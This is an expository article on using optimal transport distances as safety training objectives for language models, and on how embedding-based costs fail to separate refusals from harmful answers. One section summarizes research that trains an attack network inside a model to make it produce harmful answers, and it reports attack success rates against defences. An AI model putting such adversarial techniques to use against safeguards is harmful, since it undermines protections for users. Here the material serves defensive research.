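# Optimal Transport Distances as Safety Objectives for Language Models

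## Output distributions and the cost of moving one onto another

Optimal transport is a branch of mathematics that measures how far apart two probability distributions are by the least work needed to move one onto the other. The usual picture is reshaping one heap of sand into another, where the work depends on how much sand has to move and how far. Gaspard Monge posed the problem in 1781. Leonid Kantorovich, who had economic planning in mind, later recast it in the form that most applications use. Machine learning researchers use it to compare images, documents and biological cells, and more recently some have applied it to the safety of language models. They train a model so that its output lies far from a collection of harmful text, near a collection of acceptable text, or both.

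Training with an optimal transport distance requires a probability distribution over the model's outputs and a cost function for turning one piece of text into another. Every language model already defines the distribution, but its designers have to choose the cost function.

### From next tokens to whole responses

A language model reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) puts the size of a vocabulary built from internet text on the order of 10,000 tokens. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then usually applies the softmax function (*Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers*, 2025), which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum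 of the results. The resulting positive numbers add up to 1 and form the model's output distribution over next tokens. To generate text, the system draws a token from this distribution, appends it, and computes a new distribution, repeating these steps until it draws a special token in the vocabulary that ends the response.

Multiplying these probabilities along the way gives a distribution over whole responses. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for a response whose last token is the end symbol, and $Q$ for the model. Then

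$$Q(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} Q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the prompt is "What is in the oven?" If the model assigns probability 0.6 to "A" as the first token, 0.3 to "cake" after "A", and 0.5 to the end symbol after "A cake", then the complete response "A cake" has probability 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.09.

*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) works in the other direction, starting from a distribution over complete strings and recovering the next-token probabilities by adding up the probabilities of all strings that begin the same way. The two descriptions are therefore almost interchangeable. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out the exception, which is a next-token model that gives some probability to text that never ends. Real systems, however, cap the length of the text they process.

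A safety objective may compare distributions at either level, but the two levels are very different computationally. A next-token distribution is a list of some 10,000 numbers, and the model outputs all of them at every step. A response of 100 tokens from the same vocabulary has $10^{400}$ possible forms, which is too many to list, so we can only draw samples from the distribution over responses.

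### What ordinary fine-tuning measures

Developers first train a model on a vast body of general text and then adapt it by supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example prompts paired with responses to imitate. The standard objective is the negative log-likelihood loss. For one prompt $x$ with its recorded response $y$, and with $\theta$ standing for the model's adjustable weights, it is

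$$\ell_\theta(x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log Q_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

and training minimizes the average of this quantity over all the examples.

A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, a token at 0.5 adds about 0.69, and a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the total, so the recorded responses become more probable. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the token losses for one example add up to $-\log Q_\theta(y \mid x)$, the negative log probability of the whole response.

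This formula does not account for safety. If the examples contain harmful responses, the model learns to imitate those too, and *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) cites findings that even innocuous-looking examples can weaken the refusals a model learned earlier. Transport-based objectives are meant to address this omission.

Negative log-likelihood can also be read as a distance of sorts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of a model $Q$ from a reference distribution $R$ is

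$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(R \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} R(y) \log \frac{R(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

Splitting the logarithm gives $\sum_y R(y)\log R(y)$, which does not depend on the model, minus $\sum_y R(y) \log Q(y)$. The second term, including its minus sign, is the average negative log-likelihood of text drawn from $R$. Lowering the fine-tuning loss therefore lowers the KL divergence from whatever distribution produced the examples, up to sampling error. Baptista and colleagues show that the divergence between two distributions over complete sequences is exactly the sum of the next-token divergences, each averaged over the preceding text. They add that any replacement for KL should ideally keep some similar link between sequences and tokens. Transport costs do not automatically have this link, because a cost for swapping two tokens does not by itself determine a cost for swapping two paragraphs.

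At each position, the loss depends only on the probability of the recorded token. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is the same whether the remaining 0.1 is on a synonym or on nonsense. This causes no trouble when the model should imitate the recorded token, but it becomes a problem when the model should avoid it. In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) built a penalty of this kind, $-\log(1 - Q_\theta(y \mid x))$ for an unsafe response $y$, to compare with their transport method. They observe that it treats every alternative to the unsafe tokens alike, although some alternatives may mean the same thing as the unsafe tokens.

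Total variation, another common measure, has the same limitation. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions,

$$\mathrm{TV}(R, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{y} |R(y) - Q(y)|,$$

and it runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no output in common. Like KL, it compares the probability of each output under $R$ with the probability of that same output under $Q$. How near two different outputs are to each other never enters.

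### Ground cost, transport plan, transport cost

Transport brings nearness in through a table of prices. The ground cost $c(v, w)$ is the price, set in advance, of moving one unit of probability from output $v$ to output $w$. A transport plan, or coupling, is a second table $\gamma(v, w)$ that lists how much probability moves from each output of the first distribution to each output of the second. A plan is valid if it ships exactly what the model has and delivers exactly what the reference requires. The transport cost is the total price of the cheapest valid plan:

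$$\mathrm{OT}_c(Q, R) = \min_{\gamma \ge 0} \sum_{v}\sum_{w} \gamma(v, w)\, c(v, w)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_{w} \gamma(v, w) = Q(v) \ \text{for every } v, \qquad \sum_{v} \gamma(v, w) = R(w) \ \text{for every } w.$$

Many researchers, including Lu and colleagues, call this quantity the earth mover's distance. The objective and the constraints are linear in the entries of $\gamma$, so the problem is a linear program, and exact algorithms for linear programs have existed since the 1940s. A valid plan always exists, because one can spread the probability of each output over all destinations in proportion to what they require, but this plan is usually not optimal. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, proves that some optimal plan has at most $n + m - 1$ nonzero entries when the distributions have $n$ and $m$ outputs. Finding such a plan still takes a lot of computation,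 since a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens means a table of 100 million entries at every position of every response. Practical methods therefore use bounds or approximations.

Suppose the vocabulary has three words, "bomb", "explosive" and "cake", and the harmful reference puts all its probability on "bomb". Suppose also that moving a unit of probability between "bomb" and "explosive" costs 0.2, and between "bomb" and "cake" 0.9. The transport cost to the reference is then 0.2 for a model that always outputs "explosive" and 0.9 for one that always outputs "cake". These numbers are made up for the example; real systems usually compute the ground cost from embeddings, which are vectors that represent tokens or texts so that similar ones are close together.

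| Model's output | KL divergence from the reference | Total variation | Transport cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| always "explosive" | infinite | 1 | 0.2 |
| always "cake" | infinite | 1 | 0.9 |

The KL divergence is infinite in both rows because the formula divides by the probability that the model gives to "bomb", which is zero. Total variation is at its maximum in both because neither model shares an output with the reference. All the probability has to end up on "bomb", so there is only one valid transport plan, and the transport cost is the ground cost of that single move.

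Softmax never produces an exact zero, so the infinities are artificial, but the two models still get equal values without them. If both models give "bomb" a probability of 0.001 and keep the other 0.999 where it was, the KL divergence from the reference is $-\log 0.001$, about 6.9, for both, and total variation is 0.999 for both. The transport costs barely change and still differ, at 0.999 × 0.2, or about 0.20, and 0.999 × 0.9, or about 0.90.

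More generally, whenever the reference sits on a single output $r$, the only valid plan sends everything there, and

$$\mathrm{OT}_c(Q, R) = \sum_{v} Q(v)\, c(v, r).$$

When the target distribution puts all its probability on one word, the transport cost is the average cost of moving the model's outputs to that word. Suppose the target is "bomb", and the cost is 0.2 from "explosive" and 0.9 from "cake". A model that outputs "explosive" half the time, "cake" 30 percent of the time and "bomb" 20 percent scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.37. Shifting 0.1 of probability from "explosive" to "cake" raises the score to 0.44. The same shift leaves KL and total variation unchanged, so training on either gives no signal about which of the two words to prefer. This special case is common at the token level because a dataset normally records one next token for each context.

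The cheapest plan involves a real choice once the reference covers several outputs. Let the reference be half "bomb" and half "explosive", let the model be half "explosive" and half "cake", and let a move between "explosive" and "cake" cost 0.8. Call $s$ the amount that goes from "explosive" to "bomb". The constraints then settle everything else: $0.5 - s$ stays on "explosive", while "cake" sends $0.5 - s$ to "bomb" and $s$ to "explosive". The total price is

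$$0.2s + 0.9(0.5 - s) + 0.8s = 0.45 + 0.1s,$$

which is smallest at $s = 0$. The cheapest plan leaves the shared probability in place and carries only "cake" to "bomb", for 0.45.

Na, Na and colleagues (2026) motivate their method in *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* with a milder example of the same kind. A model must name the animal in a picture of a small cat, using a vocabulary of "cat", "kitten", "dog" and "table". The reference model favours "cat", one trained model favours "kitten", and another favours "table". KL diverges, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that stays finite, gives both trained models the same score. Under the transport cost, the "kitten" model is closer to the reference than the "table" model. This ordering is plainly better for a system that should stay close to a good reference, but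 its value is less obvious for a system that should move away from a bad one.

### Wasserstein distances and the dual form

The definition so far allows any table of non-negative prices. If the price is a metric $d$, then it is zero only between identical outputs, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third output is never cheaper than the direct move. The costs of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8 between the three words satisfy these conditions. With a metric in hand one can define the Wasserstein distances,

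$$W_1(Q, R) = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{v, w} \gamma(v, w)\, d(v, w), \qquad W_2(Q, R) = \Big(\min_{\gamma} \sum_{v, w} \gamma(v, w)\, d(v, w)^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $\gamma$ runs over the valid plans as before. Squaring makes long moves count for more. Against the reference that is all "bomb", a model split evenly between "explosive" and "cake" has $W_1 = 0.55$ but $W_2 = \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.81}$, about 0.65. Peyré proves that both are metrics on distributions in their own right. In particular they are zero only when the two distributions are identical, and they obey the triangle inequality.

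Researchers use the term "Wasserstein distance" loosely. Na and colleagues apply it to any non-negative cost, whereas Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, reserve it for costs that are a metric raised to a power. The stricter usage is useful because guarantees proved for Wasserstein distances can fail when the underlying pairwise costs violate the triangle inequality.

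Total variation also belongs to this family. It is the transport cost when every move between different outputs costs 1, so that "explosive" is as far from "bomb" as "cake" is. Peyré derives from this that, for any finite set of outputs, $W_1$ is at least the total variation times the smallest distance between two different outputs, and at most the total variation times the largest. In the three-word example, those distances are 0.2 and 0.9 and the total variation is 1, so $W_1$ must lie between 0.2 and 0.9. The two models are at opposite ends of that range.

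$W_1$ has a second definition that does not mention plans at all. Call a function $f$ on outputs 1-Lipschitz if its value never changes by more than the distance moved, that is, if $|f(v) - f(w)| \le d(v, w)$ for all $v$ and $w$. Then

$$W_1(Q, R) = \sup_{f \text{ is 1-Lipschitz}} \Big( \sum_{v} f(v)\, Q(v) - \sum_{w} f(w)\, R(w) \Big).$$

This is the dual form, and mathematicians call the equality Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality. Because a valid plan $\gamma$ moves $Q$ onto $R$, the difference between the two averages of $f$ equals $\sum_{v,w} \gamma(v, w)\,(f(v) - f(w))$. By the Lipschitz condition, this is at most $\sum_{v,w} \gamma(v, w)\, d(v, w)$, the cost of the plan. The bound holds for every valid plan, which proves the easier half of the theorem: for any 1-Lipschitz function, the difference between the averages is at most the minimum cost. The harder half is proving that some 1-Lipschitz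 function reaches that limit.

In the example, the best function $f(v)$ is the distance from $v$ to "bomb", which is 1-Lipschitz by the triangle inequality. Its average is 0 under the reference, 0.2 under the model that always outputs "explosive" and 0.9 under the model that always outputs "cake", so the differences from the reference equal the transport costs found earlier. When there are too many outputs to list, researchers can train a second neural network to approximate $f$ using only samples. Zhu and colleagues give this as a main reason for the popularity of $W_1$ in machine learning. If the ground cost is not a metric, there is still a dual, but it needs a pair of functions, $u$ and $z$, with $u(v) + z(w) \le c(v, w)$ for every $v$ and $w$.

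### Attraction, repulsion and the question of safety

A distance becomes a training objective once someone decides whether the model should make it smaller or larger. An attractive loss falls as the model's distribution nears a chosen reference. A repulsive loss falls as the model's distribution moves away from one. With $S$ for a safe reference, $H$ for a harmful reference and $D$ for any of the distances above, the simplest versions are

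$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{attract}}(\theta) = D(Q_\theta, S), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{repel}}(\theta) = -D(Q_\theta, H).$$

Ordinary fine-tuning already uses an attractive loss, with KL divergence as $D$. Na and colleagues use attraction in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for responses people prefer. Developers usually add a KL penalty at this stage to stop the model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. Na and colleagues replace that penalty with a smoothed transport cost. Lu and colleagues use repulsion. They keep the negative log-likelihood loss for everyday prompts, and for toxic prompts they add a term meant to raise the transport cost between the model's next-token distribution and the next token of a recorded unsafe response.

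*Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* combines the two. Its objective, for a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, is

$$\min_{w}\; (1 - \lambda)\,\mathrm{OT}(P_w, S) - \lambda\,\mathrm{OT}(P_w, H).$$

Here $P_w$ is a collection of training examples, each with an adjustable weight. The method therefore shifts the distribution of the training data and affects the model's outputs only indirectly, through fine-tuning on the examples with the largest weights. According to *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment*, the repulsive term creates a "robust geometric safety boundary" around the data.

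That phrase assumes that a larger distance from harmful text means a safer model. This seems true in the three-word example, where a repulsive loss built on transport favours "cake" over "explosive", as most people would, while KL and total variation don't distinguish between them. But the 0.9 is only the transport cost between two words, and none of the formulas above includes a term for how harmful an output is. An attractive loss has a definite target, because only one distribution is at Wasserstein distance zero from the reference. Many distributions are far from "bomb", and whether they are safe depends on which other outputs lie that far away.

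## Choosing the cost: which outputs count as close

Only the ground cost in a transport objective carries information about meaning, because the two distributions specify only how much probability each output has. If the ground cost is the same for every pair of different outputs, the transport cost is just total variation, up to a constant factor.

A short calculation shows how directly the prices control training. When the reference is a single output $r$, the transport cost is $S = \sum_v Q(v)\,c(v, r)$. The model sets $Q$ through its softmax scores $z_v$, and differentiating gives

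$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial z_v} = Q(v)\,\big(c(v, r) - S\big).$$

A repulsive loss therefore raises the score of every output whose cost is above the current average and lowers the score of every output whose cost is below it. The earlier model outputs "explosive" half the time, "cake" 30 percent of the time and "bomb" 20 percent, and its average cost is 0.37. The slope is 0.159 for "cake", −0.085 for "explosive" and −0.074 for "bomb", so training favours "cake". If the costs of "explosive" and "cake" are swapped, so that "explosive" costs 0.9 and "cake" 0.2, the slope for "explosive" becomes 0.195, and the same loss on the same data trains the model to output "explosive". Zhu and colleagues list a badly specified ground cost first among the choices that can make a transport method fail.

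Designers have based the transport cost on a language model's token embeddings, on encoders that turn a whole text into one vector, and on the internal states of a safety-trained model. They could also fit the cost to examples that people have labelled for harm.

### Prices from token embeddings

In *EMO*, Ren, Wu and Zhu (2023) trained language models to bring their output closer to human text, as measured by a transport cost. The cost of moving between two tokens is the cosine distance between their vectors in the output layer of a pretrained model, and it stays fixed during training. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular.

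They trust these vectors because pretraining gives similar vectors to tokens that follow the same contexts. Each time a token comes next in the training text, its output vector moves toward the model's internal state at that point. Ren and colleagues want "glad" and "happy" to be close, because writers use them interchangeably, and "cat" and "galaxy" to be far apart. Lu and colleagues use the same formula on token embeddings in their repulsive loss. Na and colleagues use Euclidean distance and found that switching to cosine changed their results only slightly.

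These costs measure how easily one token can replace another in running text. That suits an attractive loss reasonably well, since saying "happy" where the reference says "glad" is not an error. A repulsive loss needs costs that reflect differences in harm, but words that fit the same contexts can have opposite meanings. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which builds a corpus of Turkish word relations, gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". Because the two sentences are otherwise identical, standard embeddings put "hot" and "cold" close together. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) similarly observes that antonyms share a subject, such as temperature, and differ only in which end of the scale they name.

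Suppose a recorded unsafe response contains the sentence "It is safe to mix these cleaners", and the loss pushes the model away from "safe". If the transport cost from "safe" to "dangerous" is low because the two words fit the same contexts, while the cost from "safe" to "Tuesday" is high, the loss rewards "Tuesday" more than "dangerous", even though "dangerous" is the correction a person would want.

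Using deeper layers of a language model does not solve this problem by itself. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) compared the cosine similarities of synonyms, antonyms and random words at the embedding layer, a middle layer and the final layer. In Pythia, a family of open language models, synonyms and antonyms differed modestly at the embedding layer, but the difference disappeared in the later layers. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, could still recover the relation from information that overall similarity did not show.

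### Cosine distance is a squared distance

Cosine distance has a mathematical defect as well. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1,

$$\|u - v\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2 - 2\,u \cdot v = 2 - 2\cos(u, v),$$

so that $1 - \cos(u, v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|u - v\|^2$. Cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, and squared distances violate the triangle inequality. Place three unit vectors A, B and C in a plane at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees. The cosine distance is 0.5 from A to B and 0.5 from B to C, but 1.5 from A to C. The detour through B costs 1, less than the direct move. This happens at small angles too. When B lies halfway between A and C and all three are close, the direct move costs about twice as much as the detour.

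Several results about $W_1$ stop holding for a transport cost built on such prices.

The cost between distributions no longer obeys the triangle inequality. With a metric, if a safe reference is 1.5 from a harmful one, any model within 0.5 of the safe reference must be at least 1.0 from the harmful one. But if the safe reference is at A, the model at B and the harmful reference at C, the cosine transport cost from the model to the harmful reference is 0.5, half that minimum.

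The Kantorovich-Rubinstein formula, which writes the distance with a single 1-Lipschitz function, also fails. A function that changes by no more than the cost of each move can change by at most 0.5 between A and B and 0.5 between B and C, so it can change by at most 1 between A and C, where the true transport cost is 1.5. Any such function still gives a valid lower bound, but even the best one falls below the true cost. Na and colleagues accordingly restrict the single-function form to the Euclidean cost. Known lower bounds on the earth mover's distance also assume a metric, so Lu and colleagues had to prove a new one for their cosine cost.

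When the cost is a metric, some optimal plan leaves in place whatever probability the two distributions share, as in the earlier example with "bomb" and "explosive". When the cost is not a metric, there may not be such a plan. Let the model be half A and half B, and let the reference be half B and half C. Suppose moving a unit of probability costs 1.5 from A to C, but 0.5 from A to B and 0.5 from B to C. Leaving B alone and moving A to C costs 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. Moving A to B and B to C costs 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the optimal plan moves all the probability, including the half that was already in the right place.

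A designer can easily repair this by using the square root of cosine distance as the cost. On normalized embeddings, it equals the Euclidean distance divided by $\sqrt{2}$, so it is a metric and the $W_1$ theorems apply. Alternatively, the designer can keep cosine distance as the cost and take the square root of the total transport cost. That total is exactly $\tfrac{1}{2}W_2^2$ for Euclidean distance, so results about $W_2$ apply to its square root. Neither repair fixes the problem with antonyms, because square roots preserve order. If "dangerous" was closer to "safe" than "Tuesday" was, it still is.

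### Why token distances do not add up to a distance in meaning

"I will not help you" refuses a request and "I will now help you" agrees to it, but the two sentences differ in only one token. A distance that adds up token costs therefore equals $c(\text{not}, \text{now})$ for this pair. Both words commonly follow "I will", so a cost based on interchangeability would tend to be small.

Raising the price between "not" and "now" looks like the obvious remedy, but no price table can solve the problem. Consider four sentences:

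- "I will not help"
- "I will now help"
- "I will not refuse"
- "I will now refuse"

"I will not help" and "I will now refuse" are both refusals, so a distance in meaning should put them closer together than "I will not help" and "I will now help". An additive distance, which sums a cost $c$ over the token substitutions, puts the two refusals $c(\text{not}, \text{now}) + c(\text{help}, \text{refuse})$ apart, but "I will not help" and "I will now help" only $c(\text{not}, \text{now})$ apart. Since $c$ cannot be negative, the refusals are never the closer pair. The effect of swapping "not" for "now" depends on the next word, and a sum of separate token costs cannot account for that.

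Next-token losses have the same limit. At the third position, they compare distributions over the word after "I will", so they penalize "not" equally whether the model is about to write "help" or "refuse".

Transporting the tokens of one response onto those of another, regardless of position, is even worse, because "I will help, not refuse" and "I will refuse, not help" contain the same words and would be at distance zero. Zhu and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in reinforcement learning, where researchers often compare the states two agents visited but ignore the order of the visits. They conclude that order has to be built into the objects being moved, the cost function, or the set of permitted transport plans.

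For language, the natural choice is to transport whole responses. The ground cost is then defined on pairs of complete texts, so it can in principle treat the two refusals as close. This requires the designer to work with samples and to have a trustworthy distance between texts.

### Prices from sentence embeddings

A sentence encoder converts a text of any length into one vector, and developers usually train it so that texts with related content have a high cosine similarity. Computing transport costs from these vectors removes the additive limit, but recent measurements show three weaknesses that matter for safety: the costs are too uniform, they are sensitive to text length, and they reflect negation and stance poorly.

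This uniformity matters because, by the earlier bound, the transport cost lies between total variation times the smallest pairwise cost and total variation times the largest. The bound does not require the costs to form a metric, so it also applies to cosine costs. The closer the pairwise costs are to each other, the less information the transport cost can add beyond total variation.

*Sticking to the Mean* (2025) shows how pronounced this is in some encoders. It embedded every token in an encoder's vocabulary as a separate sentence and computed the cosine similarities between pairs. The last column below is the standard deviation divided by the average cosine distance.

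| Encoder | Mean cosine similarity | Standard deviation | Relative spread of prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| KaLM-v1.5 | 0.852 | 0.036 | 24% |
| instructor-large | 0.814 | 0.023 | 12% |
| e5-large | 0.731 | 0.035 | 13% |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 0.572 | 0.048 | 11% |
| sentence-t5-base | 0.417 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 0.259 | 0.248 | 33% |

A high average similarity does no harm on its own, because multiplying every cost by the same factor only rescales the loss. The relative spread of the costs matters more. By that standard, KaLM-v1.5 is better than bge-large despite having the highest average similarity, while sentence-t5-base does poorly because it gives nearly every move a cost close to 0.58. These figures are for single tokens, and the costs between full responses may be spread differently.

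The usual explanation is that embeddings cluster in a narrow cone instead of pointing in all directions. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reviews research on this, including the finding that a few coordinates with very large values can dominate cosine similarity and hide what the others encode. Standardizing the coordinates is one remedy.

Text length can also affect embedding similarity. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) recommends a placebo test that calculates how much of a trend in similarity would arise from length alone. It also warns against simple corrections, because subtracting the average vector and rescaling the remainder to unit norm reversed a genuine effect in one collection of stories. The test is especially relevant to safety objectives. If the refusals in a dataset are one sentence long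 and the harmful answers fill a page, part of the distance between them is due to length, and a loss built on that distance will partly reward short outputs.

#### Negation

Several kinds of encoder can place a sentence's negation about as close to it as a paraphrase. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder. Two long sentences about research grants, which differed only in "may be available" and "may very well be available", had a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compared a headline about polar bears and obesity with its negation and with a close paraphrase that human raters had scored 0.96 for similarity. Most of the general-purpose encoders did not place the paraphrase clearly closer to the headline than the negation.

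Each of those is a single example. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) made a more controlled comparison using the text encoders of models that match sounds to descriptions. It measured how similar other texts were to a negated description, on a scale where an unrelated text scores 0 and a paraphrase of the negated description scores 1. The affirmative version, which means the opposite, scored 1.07 on average across five versions of the CLAP model and 1.05 for WAVE-7B, so it was slightly closer than the paraphrase. Encoders for sound descriptions are a special case, but the result agrees with the text-only examples. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces the high similarity of pairs such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" to the way encoders learn meaning from surrounding words.

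#### Stance

The closest evidence to the problem of refusals comes from work on political opinions. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, asked whether the distance between two opinions predicts whether someone who holds one would endorse the other. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of 875 real statements twice, once keeping the opinion but changing the wording, and once reversing the opinion but keeping most of the wording. One statement said that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. Changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no" to "a" produced a text with a similarity of 0.87 to the original, compared with 0.82 for a rewording that kept the opinion.

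An encoder passes the test if it places statements that share an opinion closer together than statements that share wording. Guessing would succeed half the time. The researchers also tested the encoders on 11 sets of real statements with real votes or ratings.

| Encoder | Correct on real statements | Correct on rewritten statements |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
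| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% | 6.3% |

When wording and opinion conflicted, BGE-large put the reversed opinion closer about 94 percent of the time. Blair and colleagues infer that the moderate success on real statements comes almost entirely from the fact that people who agree also tend to use similar words.

Telling the encoder which side of an argument to retrieve helps little. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) gave encoders a claim and an instruction to find arguments that either support or attack it, then retrieved the texts nearest to this query. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the strongest encoder they tried, 39.7 percent of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Deleting the word that specified the side changed the similarity to wrong-side arguments by only 0.036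 on average. Adding a second model that processes the query and each argument together only reduced the error to 38.5 percent.

#### Refusals and harmful answers

Neither group measured the distance between a refusal and a harmful answer to the same question, but that pair has the same structure. Both texts name the same subject, often in the words of the prompt, but one declines to help and the other helps. Suppose the harmful reference explains how to pick a neighbour's lock, and the model might respond with either "I can't help you pick your neighbour's lock" or a racist insult that has nothing to do with locks. An encoder that tracks topic could place the refusal at a distance of 0.2 from the reference and the insult at 0.8. Moving 0.1 of probability from the refusal to the insult would then raise the transport cost by 0.06, which lowers a repulsive loss.

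Because the derivative contains the factor $Q(v)$, a model that almost never answers a question about locks with an insult initially receives almost no push toward doing so. The push grows as the insult becomes more probable, however, and nothing in the cost function stops it.

An attractive loss, which pulls the model's outputs toward a safe reference, has a milder version of the fault. If the reference consists of refusals to pick locks, a harmful answer about locks may be closer to it than a harmless, helpful answer about baking. Matching the refusals still minimizes the loss, as it should, but during training the loss penalizes the harmful answer too little.

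### Prices from a safety-trained model

A model that has learned to refuse must react differently to harmful and harmless requests, so its internal states should contain information about harm. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* uses this idea and computes its cosine costs from the last hidden state of such a model after it has read a prompt and response together. A hidden state is the vector that a layer computes at a given token. Including the prompt helps because "Yes, two spoonfuls" may be harmless or deadly depending on the question.

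Cosine distance has the same limitation here as elsewhere. It gives a unit of difference the same weight in every direction, but the state encodes topic, language, format and much else besides harm. If harm accounts for a small part of the vector, it also accounts for a small part of the distance.

The way researchers collect the states creates a further difficulty. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, point out that most released models refuse plain harmful requests, so states gathered from such requests may reveal little about the model when it behaves dangerously. They insert a small attack network between two layers and train it to make the model produce harmful answers, so that the recorded states come from a model under successful attack.

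Simko and colleagues then change the geometry itself by further training. Their loss has the form

$$\max\big(0,\; d(a, p) - d(a, n) + m\big),$$

where $a$ is a hidden state, $p$ one that should be close to it, $n$ one that should be far from it, and $m$ a required margin. The loss is zero once $n$ is farther away than $p$ by at least $m$. For harmful material, the training moves states away from their original positions and toward a common centre, while harmless states stay near their original positions and away from that centre. With 10,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful samples, the method reduced the success of attacks on the input vectors of Llama 3 8B to 5 percent, from 29 percent for earlier defences of this type. Success fell from 14 percent to zero for an attack that searches for harmful prompts. The method does not use a transport cost. It does show that labelled examples can produce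 a space in which distance has more to do with harm.

### Weighting the directions that matter

Encouragingly, the studies of negation and stance find that the vectors often contain the missing information. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined the text encoders of models that match images to captions and subtracted the embedding of each concept from that of its negation. The difference was about 31 percent as long as a full embedding, and it pointed in a similar direction from one concept to the next, with an average cosine of 0.62. For vectors of length 1, a difference of length 0.31 gives a cosine distance of only $0.31^2/2$, or about 0.05, so a concept and its negation count as close even though their embeddings encode the negation.

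A learned cost can raise its price. Let $u$ and $v$ be the embeddings of two texts and let $L$ be a matrix fitted to labelled data. The cost

$$c_L(u, v) = \|L^\top (u - v)\|^2$$

stretches the directions that help to predict the labels and shrinks or removes the rest. Blair and colleagues fitted such a matrix to participants' votes and ratings, separately for each of their 11 datasets, and left the encoder unchanged. Keeping only 20 dimensions, it ordered 77.6 percent of the real comparisons correctly and 81.1 percent of the rewritten ones, although the fitting had used no rewritten statements. The same encoder under plain cosine had scored 65.2 and 48.3 percent. A nonlinear network in place of the matrix did worse on both. Because the cost is again a squared distance, the square root is necessary before any theorem about metrics applies.

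For safety, the simplest version gives extra weight to one direction. Let $a$ be a unit vector along which harm increases, and set

$$c(u, v) = \|u - v\|^2 + \kappa\,\big(a \cdot (u - v)\big)^2.$$

Suppose the refusal about the neighbour's lock differs from the harmful answer by 0.2 along $a$ and by 0.4 in other directions, while the unrelated insult differs by 0 along $a$ and by 1 in other directions. With $\kappa = 0$, the cost is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 for the refusal and 1.00 for the insult. The weight adds $0.04\kappa$ to the refusal's cost and nothing to the insult's, so the refusal is farther from the harmful answer than the insult is only when $\kappa$ exceeds 20. Such a large weight makes the objective depend heavily on whether $a$ is the right direction.

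The direction of "not" cannot serve as $a$, because "not" appears both in refusals, such as "I will not help you", and in advice that may be harmful, such as "Do not tell your doctor". To determine $a$, someone has to supply examples that differ in harm.

Weighting one distinction can also weaken others. Sparacino and colleagues retrained their encoders to separate supporting from attacking arguments, which reduced Qwen3-Embedding-8B's wrong-side retrievals from 39.7 to 2 percent. But on another dataset, the share of its retrievals that took the right side of the wrong topic rose from 5.6 to 12.9 percent, and for Instructor-XL that share rose from 7.5 to 22.6 percent. The researchers call this topical collapse. Mixing in off-topic examples and artificially reversed arguments partly corrected the problem for Qwen, but similar mixtures brought back many of the stance errors in the two smaller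 encoders. A harm-weighted cost could fail in the same way. An attractive loss based only on harm would count a soup recipe as close to a careful answer about medication, since both are harmless.

### The objection about labels

A harm-aware cost requires a detailed judgment of how harmful each output is. Part of the appeal of a transport loss is that it seems to avoid this requirement by using only a small reference set and a ready-made embedding. Similarly, counter-fitting, a technique that pushes antonyms apart in an existing embedding, needs ready-made lists of antonyms, as *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* notes.

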